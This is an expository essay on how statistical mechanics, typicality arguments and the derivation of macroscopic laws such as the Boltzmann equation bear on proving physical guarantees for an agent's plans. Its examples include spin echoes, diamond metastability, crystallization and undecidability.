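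Typicality guarantees also do not chain together as commuting squares do. Suppose one theorem shows that nearly all microstates in macrostate A reach B, and another shows that all but a share δ of those in B reach C. If A is "all on the left" and B is "evenly spread", the microstates that arrive from A keep their original volume, so they fill only about 2^-N of B. Unless δ is smaller than that, the second theorem could be true even if none of them reach C.

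Lebowitz avoids this problem by assuming that the microstates arriving in B behave from then on like typical members of B. They are not typical in every respect, since reversing their velocities would send them all back to A. A verifier therefore needs either a proof that they behave typically in the relevant respect, or a single theorem that covers the whole evolution from A to C and applies μ only at the start.

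The same statistics give wrong answers about the past. Most microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to further melting, but because the laws of physics are symmetric in time, most of them also came from a higher-entropy state in which more of the ice had melted. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to apply the measure to a low-entropy starting state instead of the present one. Taken as far back as possible, this reasoning leads to the *past hypothesis*, that the universe began with extremely low entropy. An agent therefore can't work out how a crystal was made by treating its present microstate as a random draw from its macrostate.

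### Which measure, and does it still apply?

A claim about "most" microstates depends on the measure μ, since another measure could give nearly all its weight to the exceptions. Goldstein asks for a measure that people could have agreed on before considering the phenomenon, and that doesn't change as the system evolves. Phase-space volume meets the second condition by Liouville's theorem. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) concludes that this constancy is the only defensible argument for using volume, and that volume is the only measure that has it. For a single law of motion, however, other measures can also stay constant, such as one that puts all its weight on one repeating path.

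Werndl therefore adds a second premise, roughly that the probabilities a real preparation produces change only slightly if we shift them slightly in phase space. Her premises may allow several measures, but these agree about what is typical. Other writers are not convinced that anyone has justified the measure. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) still describes it as imposed by hand and supported only by its success in accounting for familiar observations.

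An older justification uses *ergodicity*, the property that the share of time a system spends in each region equals that region's share of the volume. Goldstein objects that a gas of 10^20 particles would need a time of order 10^(10^20), whether in seconds or years, to visit the whole shell. An average over that time can't be used to predict the result of an experiment lasting a few hours.

A separate dispute is about the role of the dynamics. If particles never moved, the equilibrium region would be just as large, but a gas on the left side of its container would stay there. *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics* (Frigg, 2009) reviews three typicality explanations and argues that two fail because they ignore how the system moves. *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws* (Lazarovici and Reichert, 2013) defends the typicality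 account. Goldstein thinks the motion would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep a gas out of such an enormous region for long. That may satisfy a physicist who wants an explanation, but a verifier can't accept it as a proof step until someone defines "special" and shows that the law of motion isn't special in that sense.

For an agent, the most important objection is about how systems are prepared. Lebowitz assumes that when an experimenter sets up a system in some macrostate, its microstate is typical of that macrostate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Albert doubts that we are entitled to assume this for a gas in a laboratory, and prefers to apply the measure once, to the beginning of the universe. An agent can't carry out that calculation, so it has to make an assumption about the laboratory. The obvious assumption, that the prepared microstate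 is typical, is wrong in one well-known experiment.

### Hahn's spin echo

Boltzmann answered Loschmidt partly by saying that nobody could reverse the motion of every molecule, as *Loschmidt Echo* (2012) recounts. In 1950 the American physicist Erwin Hahn reported an experiment that does something similar to atomic nuclei. Hahn (1950), in *Spin Echoes*, describes placing liquids in a strong magnetic field and sending in short pulses of radio waves. One of the liquids was glycerine, whose hydrogen nuclei are protons, which act as tiny magnets. The basic experiment has four steps:

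1. A first pulse tips the protons so that they all point the same way, at right angles to the field. Together they produce a signal in a coil around the sample.
2. The protons rotate around the direction of the field, millions of times a second. The field is slightly uneven, so some rotate faster than others. They soon point in all directions, and the signal dies away.
3. After a time τ, about half a thousandth of a second in one of the glycerine runs, a second pulse hits the sample.
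4. After a further time τ, with no further pulse, the signal comes back. This is the *echo*.

The arithmetic is simplest if the second pulse reflects each proton's angle, as in the version that Lavis analyses in *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered* (2004). After time τ, a proton rotating at rate ω is at angle ωτ from the protons' shared starting direction. The pulse changes this angle to −ωτ, and rotating for another interval τ brings it back to zero. This happens whatever ω is, so all the protons line up at the same moment. Hahn's simplest worked example instead used two identical quarter-turn pulses, which bring back half of the original signal in an idealised calculation.

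Lavis simulated 500 such magnets with randomly chosen rotation rates. Their combined magnetism fell quickly from its maximum and then fluctuated around zero. A pulse at time 100 reflected their directions, and they lined up again at time 200, as they always do if they start aligned. If their directions at time 100 had been random and independent, the chance of finding all 500 within a given hundredth of the circle at time 200 would have been 10^-1000.

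The magnetism just before the pulse does not predict whether the pulse will produce an echo. A second sample whose protons point in random directions for some other reason also has zero magnetism, but the same pulse produces no echo in it. So there is no exact coarse law for magnetism alone, and the coarse model needs a history variable that records when the protons last pointed the same way. *Information in statistical physics* identifies the hidden order as a correlation between each proton's direction and the strength of the field at its location, which a coil that measures only the total magnetism can't detect.

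Physicists disagree about whether entropy falls during the echo. Lavis says that Boltzmann entropy does, and considers this a good example of how a law can hold with high probability but not with certainty. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) argues that the macrostates should include the correlations between the protons' directions and the molecules' motion, and defines an entropy on them that never decreases. On either view, the agent will wrongly predict that the signal is gone for good if its model tracks only magnetism.

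The protons in this experiment hardly affect one another, which makes them much easier to reverse than the colliding molecules of a gas. The echo still weakens as τ grows, partly because Hahn's pulse doesn't reverse the effect of the forces between protons. But by the early 1970s, according to *Loschmidt echo in many-spin systems* (2017), Horst Kessemeier, Won-Kyu Rhim, Alex Pines and John Waugh had reversed that effect too.

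The echo is also easy to destroy. When Lavis slightly changed the magnets' rotation rates at the moment of reflection, the magnets no longer lined up. Directly constructing a microstate whose magnets will line up later would require adjusting each one individually. The experimenter avoids this by letting the system evolve away from the ordered state and then reversing it, so the liquid itself produces the necessary correlations.

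### What a verifier has to assume

A probability under μ applies to a laboratory system only if we assume something about how the system got into its starting state. The simplest assumption is that the microstate is drawn at random from μ restricted to the starting macrostate. *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) uses an assumption of this kind to derive fluid laws from a random initial configuration of colliding spheres.

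A weaker premise is often enough. Let p be the actual probability distribution of the microstates that a preparation produces. Suppose that p never gives a set of microstates more than K times the probability that μ gives it within the macrostate. Then

the actual probability of failure ≤ Kδ.

For 10^22 gas particles with δ = 2^-N, the bound would still be about 10^(−2.9 × 10^21) even if K were as large as 10^(10^20). The verifier therefore needs only a reason to believe that the preparation doesn't make the exceptions more likely by an even larger factor, and doesn't have to settle the philosophers' dispute about the exact measure.

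Ordinary selection can't favour the exceptions that much. If somebody prepares a billion samples of gas and keeps the one that behaves most strangely, the chance that it is an exception is at most a billion times δ, which is still negligible. But if δ is as large as one in a million, choosing among a million samples raises that bound to 1, and nothing is guaranteed. The spin echo shows that a process can also reach the exceptions without trying samples one by one. For the 500 simulated magnets, the history and the pulse together make K at least 10^1000. A proposer that searches for plans may be another source of selection.

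A low-probability exception is therefore harmless only if nothing in the preparation, the choice of sample or the plan has selected for it. The verifier has to check this for the whole sequence of actions. "Wait for the signal to fade" and "apply a pulse" are each ordinary actions, and a sample drawn at random from the zero-magnetism macrostate would almost certainly give no echo. If the verifier draws a new state from μ after the wait, it loses the correlations that the pulse uses. It should apply μ once, to the state in which the preparation began, and include every later action in the law of motion.

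Even if all these premises hold, a figure such as 10^(−3 × 10^21) understates the agent's risk of failure because it excludes the chance of a leak or a miscalibrated gauge. That chance may be one in a thousand, and it enters the expected utility calculation separately.

### Why diamond lasts

The molecules of a gas soon scatter through the whole box. In a solid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the molecules vibrate around fixed positions in a lattice, so the system can reach only a small part of its energy shell. The size of a region of the shell can therefore be a very poor guide to what a solid will do.

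Diamond is an extreme case. At room temperature and pressure the stable form of carbon is graphite, and converting diamond to graphite would release about 2.9 kilojoules of free energy per mole. Dividing this by the gas constant and the temperature gives about 1.17 per atom. If we count the microstates of the carbon and the surrounding room together, the graphite region is therefore larger than the diamond region by a factor of e^1.17, or about 3, per atom. Removing the partition from a box of gas enlarges the available region by a factor of only 2 per particle. Yet the gas spreads out in a fraction of a second, while diamonds that volcanoes carried to the surface hundreds of millions of years ago have not turned into graphite.

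The difference is that carbon atoms have to break strong bonds before they can rearrange. A structure that isn't the most stable one, but that such a barrier holds in place, is *metastable*. In a simple model, an atom vibrates ν times a second and crosses a barrier of energy B at a rate of

ν e^(−B/kT),

where T is the absolute temperature. With ν = 4 × 10^13, which matches the fastest vibrations in diamond, and a barrier of 2 electronvolts, an atom at 300 kelvin waits about three trillion years on average. At 1,200 kelvin it waits about six millionths of a second. Breaking a single carbon–carbon bond takes about 3.6 electronvolts. In practice, diamond kept away from oxygen turns into graphite at a noticeable rate only above roughly 1,500 °C.

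A barrier delays a change but doesn't prevent it, so a guarantee about a solid needs a time limit, which depends on the goal. With the 2-electronvolt barrier, for example, about 1,800 atoms cross every second in a cubic centimetre of diamond. If each crossing leaves a permanent defect that spoils five atoms, the goal of having no defects would fail within about a millisecond, while the goal G, that 99% of the atoms have four carbon neighbours, would survive for about six billion years. This estimate assumes that the crossings are independent. If a patch of graphite made it easier for neighbouring atoms to convert, G could fail much sooner.

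To use statistical mechanics here, the verifier has to restrict μ to microstates on the diamond side of the barrier and then bound the chance that the crystal crosses the barrier during the relevant period. The bound has to cover everything the plan does to the crystal, including heating it.

The barrier also matters while the crystal is growing. Diamond reactors usually run at pressures where graphite is the stable form. They produce diamond because of the rates of the competing reactions, in particular because hydrogen atoms remove graphite from the surface faster than they remove diamond. A proof that the reactor will make diamond has to include those rates, because the sizes of the regions alone would imply graphite.

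## Which macroscopic laws have been derived from atomic ones

A proof that a reactor will make diamond depends on laws about coarse variables, such as how quickly heat moves through the gas and how quickly carbon builds up on the seed crystal. When read as claims about atoms, these are *bridging laws*, which connect coarse variables to the underlying microstates. Engineers get nearly all of them by measurement. A verifier can accept a measured law as a premise, but deriving the law from the motion of atoms removes that premise from the proof. Mathematicians have found such derivations for thin gases but have proved much less about solids.

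### Lanford's theorem

The simplest model of a gas consists of hard spheres, identical balls that move in straight lines and bounce off one another without losing energy. The coarse variable is a function f(t, x, v), the density of spheres at position x with velocity v at time t. It contains far more detail than pressure and temperature, but it doesn't record which sphere is where.

Ludwig Boltzmann proposed a coarse law for f in 1872, when, as the mathematician Sergio Simonella recalls, scientists only partly accepted that matter is made of atoms. For hard spheres the law is

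∂f/∂t + v·∇f = ∫∫ (f′f₁′ − f f₁) ((v − v₁)·ω)₊ dω dv₁.

The left side is the rate at which f changes along the path of a freely moving sphere. The right side counts collisions at one place. The product f f₁ stands for collisions between spheres with velocities v and v₁, which knock spheres out of velocity v, and f′f₁′ stands for collisions that knock spheres into that velocity. The vector ω points from one centre to the other at contact. The last factor is the speed at which the two spheres approach along that line, or zero if they are moving apart.

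Multiplying f by f₁ assumes that two spheres about to collide are independent. Physicists call this assumption *molecular chaos*. Collisions constantly create correlations between spheres, so deriving the equation requires proving that these correlations rarely matter.

Oscar Lanford gave the first such proof in 1975. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues explain it and its main limitation in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026). Lanford let the number of spheres grow while their diameter shrank, and started them almost independently of one another. He proved that in the limit, the fraction of spheres in any range of positions and velocities follows Boltzmann's equation. An irreversible coarse law can therefore follow from reversible mechanics. But the theorem covers only a small fraction of the *mean free time*, the average time between two collisions of the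 same sphere, which is about 0.15 nanoseconds in ordinary air. Most of the spheres have not yet collided by the end of the period it covers. The period is this short because Lanford wrote the density at time t as a series whose nth term can be as large as (Ct)^n for some constant C, so the series is guaranteed to converge only while t is below 1/C.

### The theorem of Deng, Hani and Ma

Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, removed this limit. In three dimensions, their theorem has four premises:

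1. The gas consists of N hard spheres of diameter ε that obey Newton's laws. Lengths are fractions of the size of the region that the gas occupies.
2. Nε² is about 1. This choice, the *Boltzmann–Grad scaling*, keeps the mean free time fixed as the spheres shrink. The spheres' share of the space is then roughly ε, so the gas becomes more and more dilute.
3. The start is random. Each sphere has a position and velocity drawn from the same density f₀, independently of the others except that no two spheres may overlap. The number of spheres is also random, which simplifies the calculation.
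4. Boltzmann's equation has a solution f that starts from f₀ and lasts until some time t_fin, with f(t, x, v) ≤ A e^(−2β|v|²) throughout, so that very fast spheres are rare. The starting density f₀ must also be reasonably smooth.

Let f_s be the joint density of s spheres, and let z_j be the position and velocity of the jth. If ε is small enough, then at every time up to t_fin and for every s up to |log ε|,

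∫ |f_s(t, z₁, …, z_s) − f(t, z₁) ⋯ f(t, z_s)| dz₁ ⋯ dz_s ≤ ε^θ,

apart from a correction for overlapping spheres. The exponent θ is a positive number that depends only on the dimension. For s = 1 this bounds the error of Boltzmann's equation, and for larger s it shows that the spheres stay nearly independent.

The fourth premise concerns only the coarse law, but it isn't easy to meet. Bodineau and colleagues note that mathematicians can prove the long-time existence of solutions only in special settings, such as when the gas starts close to equilibrium.

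With s = 1 and s = 2, the theorem gives a guarantee for most microstates, like those in the previous section. Let X be the actual fraction of spheres in some range of positions and velocities, and let p be the fraction that Boltzmann's equation predicts. The two bounds together limit the average of (X − p)² to about 5ε^θ, so by Chebyshev's inequality

P(|X − p| > η) ≤ 5ε^θ/η².

The coarse law therefore holds to within η, with a failure probability δ of at most 5ε^θ/η². δ shrinks only as a power of ε, far more slowly than 2^-N, and the theorem doesn't specify θ. Deng and colleagues expect the best possible value for single spheres to be just under 1. For molecules in a 10-centimetre box, ε is about 3.7 × 10^-9. If the theorem applied there with θ = 1, the chance of an error above one percentage point would be at most about 2 in 10,000. With θ = 0.01, the bound would be far above 1 and would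 guarantee nothing.

### Getting past the first collisions

Lanford's result can't be extended to a longer period just by dividing the period into short layers of length τ and applying his argument to each. This fails for the same reason that typicality guarantees don't chain together. His argument requires the spheres to be independent at the start of each layer. They are at the start of the first, but by the end of it some have collided and are no longer independent.

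One might hope that small correlations at the start of a layer always lead to small correlations at its end. Deng and colleagues use Loschmidt's reversal to show that no such rule can hold, for any natural measure of how large the correlations are:

1. Suppose that the rule is true and that the gas reaches time τ with small correlations.
2. Reverse every velocity. The correlations are exactly as large as before.
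3. By the rule, the reversed gas should follow Boltzmann's equation for another τ, and its entropy should keep rising.
4. But the reversed spheres retrace their paths to the starting state, where the entropy was lower. The rule is therefore false.

So the proof has to track where the correlations came from as well as their size. Deng and colleagues split the joint density into an independent part and *cumulants*, which measure how far each group of spheres departs from independence. They expand the independent part back only to the start of the current layer, where they already know it is close to the Boltzmann solution. They trace the cumulants back to time zero. They can bound the series for the cumulants because correlations are rare. For a group of h spheres, the cumulant is at most ε^(αh), for some positive constant α.

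To prove this bound, they sort the possible collision histories by pattern and draw each pattern as a diagram, with a point for every collision and a line for every sphere's flight between collisions. The number ρ counts the independent loops in the diagram. A loop appears, for example, when two spheres collide, bounce off others and then meet again. Each additional loop multiplies the number of possible patterns by at most a power of |log ε|, but it also requires a precise coincidence, which multiplies the pattern's probability by a positive power of ε. When ε is small, the drop in probability far outweighs the growth in the number of patterns. Proving this for every diagram is the most delicate part of the nearly 200-page paper, and relies on an algorithm that cuts each diagram into small pieces whose probabilities are easier to bound.

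### From the Boltzmann equation to fluids

The equations of fluid mechanics use even fewer variables, namely the density, average velocity and temperature at each place. In 1900 David Hilbert asked mathematicians to derive such equations from the motion of atoms, with Boltzmann's equation as the intermediate step. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), mathematicians had already had some success in deriving the fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation, but their derivation of Boltzmann's equation from the motion of atoms was incomplete.

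Deng and colleagues (2025) combine the two steps for spheres in a periodic box. In the first limit, ε shrinks while α = Nε² stays fixed, which gives Boltzmann's equation. In the second, α grows, and each sphere collides so often that the velocities at each place settle into a bell-shaped distribution. The coarse variables density, average velocity and temperature describe that distribution completely. Depending on how the flow is set up, the result is the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which describe slow flow with viscosity and heat conduction, or the compressible Euler equations, which leave viscosity out. The errors of the two steps add up, as in any chain of approximate models.

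Shan Gao, a philosopher of science, accepts the mathematics but disputes on physical grounds that this solves Hilbert's problem (*Comment on “Hilbert’s Sixth Problem”*, 2025). He argues that the spheres' share of the volume goes to zero, so the equations describe a rescaled dilute gas and not a dense fluid. He adds that molecular chaos fails in dense fluids, where the same molecules keep colliding with one another.

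The first objection is correct about the theorem's scope. The molecules of a simple liquid fill nearly half of the space, so the theorem does not cover water. The second doesn't affect the theorem in the dilute limit, because the bound on the cumulants implies that the correlations stay small there. The remaining disagreement is about how much Hilbert was asking for. Deng and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the problem as resolved "in the case of a rarefied, hard sphere gas". They do not seem to have published a reply to Gao.

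### A litre of air

A cubic box 10 centimetres wide holds a litre of air, or about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules at room temperature. Each molecule is roughly 0.37 nanometres across, so ε is about 3.7 × 10^-9 and α is about 340,000. A molecule crossing the box collides about 1.5 million times, or roughly four times α. The molecules take up less than a thousandth of the space, so the air is dilute.

The 2025 theorem also requires that

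α × A × t ≪ (log|log ε|)^(1/2),

where A is the bound on the size of the solution, t is the length of the period and ≪ means "is far below". For the litre of air, the right side is about 1.7. Even if A and t are both 1, the left side is 200,000 times larger. The right side grows extraordinarily slowly as the spheres shrink:

| Sphere diameter as a fraction of the box | Right side of the condition |
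|---|---|
| 3.7 × 10^-9 (air in a 10 cm box) | 1.7 |
| 10^-100 | 2.3 |
| 10^(−10^43) | 10 |
| 10^(−10^(5 × 10^10)) | 340,000 |

The condition is probably stricter than necessary. With α fixed at 1, the 2024 proof allows t to grow like log|log ε|, which is about 3 for the litre of air. Deng and colleagues don't expect this to be the best possible rate, and they ask whether t could grow like |log ε|. That would be about 19, still far below 340,000.

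Deng and colleagues proved a theorem about the limit as ε approaches zero. The numbers fail for a litre of air, but this is no criticism of their work, because they didn't offer the theorem as an error bound for a gas of a given size. A verifier reasoning about a real container still needs an error bound at a particular ε, which the theorem does not supply.

The evidence that air obeys these equations comes from experiments. In 1860, for example, James Clerk Maxwell predicted from a model of colliding molecules that a gas's viscosity would not depend on its density. To his surprise, this was what the model implied, and he confirmed it by measurement a few years later. The theorem helps explain why the equations work, but a proof about the air in a laboratory still has to assume them on the basis of measurements.

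### Softer molecules

Unlike hard spheres, real molecules repel each other at short range and attract each other slightly farther out. Two results from late 2026 extend the theorem to smoother forces.

An internal OpenAI model produced the first result, which OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The result derives Boltzmann's equation for long times in three dimensions, for a class of forces that may include attraction. The second, *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026), treats purely repulsive forces that act only within a distance ε.

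Soft particles cause two problems that hard spheres do not. First, a few hard spheres can collide only a limited number of times, however they start, but no such limit is available for soft particles. Deng, Jiang and Wu therefore group a long burst of collisions among a few particles into a "box". They record how the burst begins and ends but ignore the number of collisions in between, which is a small coarse-graining inside the proof. Second, a soft collision takes time, so a third particle may join before it ends. These events need separate treatment, but their rarity helps the estimates.

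Deng, Jiang and Wu prove the same kind of bound as before, ε^θ, in two or more dimensions. By their account, OpenAI's theorem covers more kinds of force but gives no rate of convergence. Without a rate, the error could still be large at ε = 10^-9, or even at 10^-1000, so a verifier can't get a δ for any particular gas from the theorem. Neither theorem covers the chemical reactions between hydrogen and methane that a diamond reactor depends on.

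### Why atoms form crystals

Physicists have known for over a century that most solids are crystals, but proving that atoms should arrange themselves this way is hard. The *crystallization problem* is to show that, for a given law of force, the lowest-energy arrangement of many atoms is a regular lattice. The problem concerns matter at absolute zero, so it leaves out heat and motion.

A proof must show that the lattice has lower energy than every other arrangement, including disordered ones, not just those reached by small displacements of the atoms. This is easier in two dimensions because the lowest-energy local arrangement also fills the plane. Six discs fit exactly around a seventh, and repeating the pattern produces the triangular lattice. In three dimensions, thirteen atoms with a typical pair force have the lowest energy when twelve of them form an icosahedron around the thirteenth,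 but icosahedra cannot fill space. A large crystal therefore cannot have the lowest-energy arrangement for each small group of atoms.

Florian Theil's *A proof of crystallization in two dimensions* (2006) covers pair forces that repel strongly at close range, have a narrow preferred distance and fade quickly beyond it. For these forces, the lowest possible energy per atom approaches that of the triangular lattice as the number of atoms grows. Weinan E and Dong Li proved a similar result for the honeycomb lattice in 2009 by adding an energy that depends on the angles between bonds. In three dimensions, Lisa Flatley and Theil (2015) found pair and three-atom forces for which the lowest possible energy per atom approaches that of the face-centred cubic lattice.

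Edoardo Mainini and Ulisse Stefanelli studied a model of carbon in *Crystallization in carbon nanostructures* (2014). If the atoms must lie in a plane, the lowest-energy arrangements are patches of graphene, the single sheets that make up graphite. Rolled-up structures such as nanotubes have lower energy than flat sheets when the atoms may leave the plane. The model uses simplified forces between neighbouring atoms, whereas the energy of real carbon comes from the quantum mechanics of its electrons.

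Papers from autumn 2026 address narrower questions or other models. *On Minima of 3D Lennard-Jones Lattice Energy and FCC-Tetragonal-Simple Hexagonal Phase Transitions* (2026) compares the energies of lattices under a standard model of the force between simple atoms, but does not consider disordered arrangements. *Local crystallization in three-dimensional quantization* (2026) studies the related problem of placing points so that the average location in space is close to one of them. According to that paper, it is still unknown in three dimensions whether the best lattice also beats all non-lattice arrangements. *The charge dependent hard-sphere model* (2026) examines a model in which polycrystals, which are made of crystal grains set at different angles, have low energy. None of the three papers is about carbon. AI systems now prove new theorems in hours, so the list of solved cases could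 grow quickly.

Carbon's lowest-energy arrangement at ordinary pressure is graphite, so even a theorem that identified this arrangement would not give an agent what it needs to make diamond. A proof about diamond needs a theorem about the energy barrier between diamond and graphite.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Some questions about materials are *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved this for a basic quantum property, the spectral gap, in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). The gap is the difference between a material's lowest energy and the next lowest, in the limit of an infinitely large sample. It strongly affects how the material behaves near absolute zero.

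"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" describes a family of two-dimensional model materials, each with the same interaction between neighbouring sites everywhere. The interaction encodes a computer program, and whether the material has a spectral gap depends on whether that program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts, so none can tell for every material whether it has a spectral gap.

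Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto reached a similar conclusion about relaxation towards equilibrium in *Undecidability in quantum thermalization* (2021). They showed that, for chains of quantum particles with identical interactions between neighbours and a simple starting state, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the long-run average of a given quantity will equal the equilibrium value that statistical mechanics predicts.

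Neither theorem prevents proofs about particular materials. For example, Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki proved in 1987 that a certain chain of quantum magnets has a gap. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will crash, but Astrée answered that question for the A380's control software.

The theorems also concern infinitely large systems. A finite piece of one of these model materials has finitely many energy levels, which a computer could calculate in principle. In practice, a visible sample has far too many to calculate, and results from small samples can be misleading. Some of the models that Cubitt and colleagues constructed seem to have one kind of behaviour up to an enormous size and then switch to the other.

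For any consistent set of axioms, the family also includes individual materials whose gap the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. These materials are artificial, with a huge number of possible states at each site and interactions designed to run a program. An agent that can choose its materials can avoid them, but it should still expect a suggester to fail sometimes, because no proof search succeeds for every material that someone can describe.

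### The dispute over physical guarantees

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed controlling advanced AI with machines that come with mathematical proofs of safety, including proofs about physical devices. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such strong guarantees are unlikely in the near term. A proof is about a system of symbols, and its result applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. He says that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules for a prover to work from, and that even if they had them, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

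Omohundro replied that the relevant physics is known. Ordinary matter consists of nuclei and electrons, and physicists have tested the laws that govern them to many decimal places. He also pointed out that engineers can design systems to make the proofs easy, so nobody has to verify whatever system happens to exist.

Physicists can write down the equation for the electrons and nuclei in water, but they can solve it only approximately, and the freezing point they calculate depends on the approximation. Soohaeng Yoo, Xiao Cheng Zeng and Sotiris Xantheas calculated in 2009 that ice melts at 417 kelvin (144 °C) with one widely used approximation. Pablo Piaggi and colleagues obtained 312 kelvin (39 °C) with a newer one in 2021. Other methods come within about ten degrees of the true value, 273 kelvin. None of these approximations has a proved error bound, and researchers judge them largely by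 comparing their results with measurements.

A mathematical derivation of water's freezing point would be harder than solving the crystallization problem for ice, because it would have to cover warm, moving molecules and compare the crystal with the liquid. It would also not determine when a given sample freezes, because the freezing point is only the temperature at which ice and water are equally stable. Very pure droplets can stay liquid down to nearly −40 °C.

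Omohundro is right that the microscopic law is known, but that doesn't settle the argument, because most of the steps from that law to the coarse ones are missing. The litre of air shows how large the gap can be even for a simple gas. His point about design is stronger. Someone who needs ice to stay solid can rely on the measured freezing point and keep the ice at −30 °C, which leaves a wide margin for error.

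Such a margin helps more in some tasks than in others. Storing diamond at 300 kelvin, for instance, requires only a rough lower limit on the barrier that keeps its atoms in place. In the simple model from the previous section, a barrier of 1.43 electronvolts would be enough to meet the 99% goal for a year. That is less than half the energy needed to break a carbon–carbon bond, so an estimate of the barrier could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

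Predictions of diamond growth are more sensitive to error, because the result depends on whether the reactions that build diamond are faster than those that build graphite. At 1,200 kelvin, an error of 0.1 electronvolts in one barrier changes that reaction's rate by a factor of about 2.6, which could be enough to change which material forms faster. Designers can look for conditions in which diamond forms much faster than graphite, and reactor operators have found some by experiment.

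Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist in software testing, objected that a proof of this kind still requires someone to show that the *world model*, the formal description of the physical system, covers everything that can happen. A program can check that everything the model allows meets the goal, but for a real object, the claim that the model leaves nothing out is based on observation.

Careful design reduces the number of such claims, but some always remain. The storage calculation, for example, assumes that atoms leave their places only by crossing the barrier. Diamond burns in air at around 800 °C, far below the temperature at which it turns into graphite by itself. A model that contains only carbon atoms leaves out this reaction with oxygen, so every theorem about the model can be correct even if the real crystal burns to carbon dioxide.

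## Choosing the coarse variables and tying the goal to them

A verifier needs coarse variables whose current values predict their future values well enough to support a proof about an action, and whose final values determine whether the atoms satisfy G. Variables that are good for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

Temperature and density, for example, can be predictable without distinguishing diamond from graphite. Suppose one jar holds diamond powder whose grains fill 64% of the space, and an identical jar holds a solid block of graphite. Both contents average about 2.25 grams per cubic centimetre. If the jars stand in an insulated cupboard, their temperature and density won't change for years, so today's readings predict next year's almost perfectly. But nearly every atom in the powder has four carbon neighbours, and no atom in the graphite does.

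In the toy crystal with random filling, a variable can also meet one demand without meeting the other. The current number of vacancies is enough to predict future numbers of vacancies, but not to determine whether the crystal meets the goal of at least 88 fully bonded sites. The number of fully bonded sites determines this by definition, but it isn't enough to predict its own future. A count of 88 may mean three vacancies, or four packed into a square. The chance that the count changes at the next step is 3% with three vacancies and 4% with four.

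Recording both numbers isn't enough either. Three vacancies in a row and three along a diagonal both leave 89 fully bonded sites. If the next atom fills the middle vacancy, the number of fully bonded sites rises to 91 for the row but only 90 for the diagonal.

The full microstate always does both jobs, but an agent needs a much shorter description that also does both. Researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing one.

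### Informational closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define when a coarse description predicts itself as well as the atoms could predict it. Let X_t be the microstate at time t and Z_t = c(X_t) its macrostate. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, on average. The coarse process is *informationally closed* if, for every number of steps L,

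I(Z up to t; Z from t+1 to t+L) = I(X up to t; Z from t+1 to t+L).

The right side can't be smaller than the left, because anyone who knows the fine history can work out the coarse one. When the two sides are equal, atomic details don't improve any forecast of the macrostate. The formula uses the whole coarse history, so the agent may remember earlier readings, as it has to in the spin echo.

Rosas and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to causal closure, which requires every difference between fine histories that affects the future of Z to also appear in the coarse history. They add that causal closure supports conclusions about cause and effect only if X includes everything relevant. A model of heated diamond that omits oxygen does not meet this requirement.

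Their examples include the Ehrenfest model, a simple picture of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, so the count is informationally closed. The count determines whether the goal "at least half the molecules are in the first chamber" is met, but not whether "molecule 7 is in the first chamber" is met, unless one chamber is empty.

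The same gap appears with the energy of a model magnet. Rosas and colleagues show that this energy is closed if swapping any two spins leaves it unchanged. With no outside field, reversing every spin also leaves it unchanged, so the energy doesn't determine whether most spins point up.

A closed coarse variable may not determine whether the goal G holds. A coarse-graining map that sends every microstate to the number 1 is closed, because both sides of the equation are zero. Rosas and colleagues point out that a variable that is pure noise is closed too. They set such cases aside by asking what computation each level performs, but a level can perform a real computation that has nothing to do with G. In one of their cellular automata, each new cell is the sum of three old ones, with even sums recorded as 0 and odd sums as 1. On a ring of cells, the parity of the number of ones never changes,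 so its current value predicts its future values perfectly, but it doesn't determine where the ones are.

If every macrostate also determines whether G holds, closure makes the coarse forecast of G as good as any forecast from the atoms. We can look for such a description by starting from the goal and splitting macrostates only where prediction requires it. For the goal of having no vacancies, we start with one macrostate for crystals with no vacancies and another for crystals with some. Under random filling, a crystal with one vacancy has a 1% chance of entering the first macrostate at the next step, and crystals with more vacancies have no chance, so crystals with one vacancy need their own macrostate. Crystals with two vacancies then have a 2% chance of entering that new macrostate, so they need their own too. Repeating this gives each number of vacancies its own macrostate, which makes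 the vacancy count the coarse variable. For "at least 88 fully bonded sites", the same procedure also has to separate crystals by the shapes their vacancies form, which makes the description much longer.

### Causal abstraction

Informational closure concerns a system that runs by itself, but an agent wants to know what will happen if it acts. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, compare two models that each have an equation for every variable. An intervention replaces some of the equations with fixed values. Let P_X^do(i) be the probability distribution over fine states after intervention i, and let ω translate fine interventions into coarse ones. The coarse model Y is an *exact transformation* of the fine model X if

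c(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i)) for every permitted fine intervention i.

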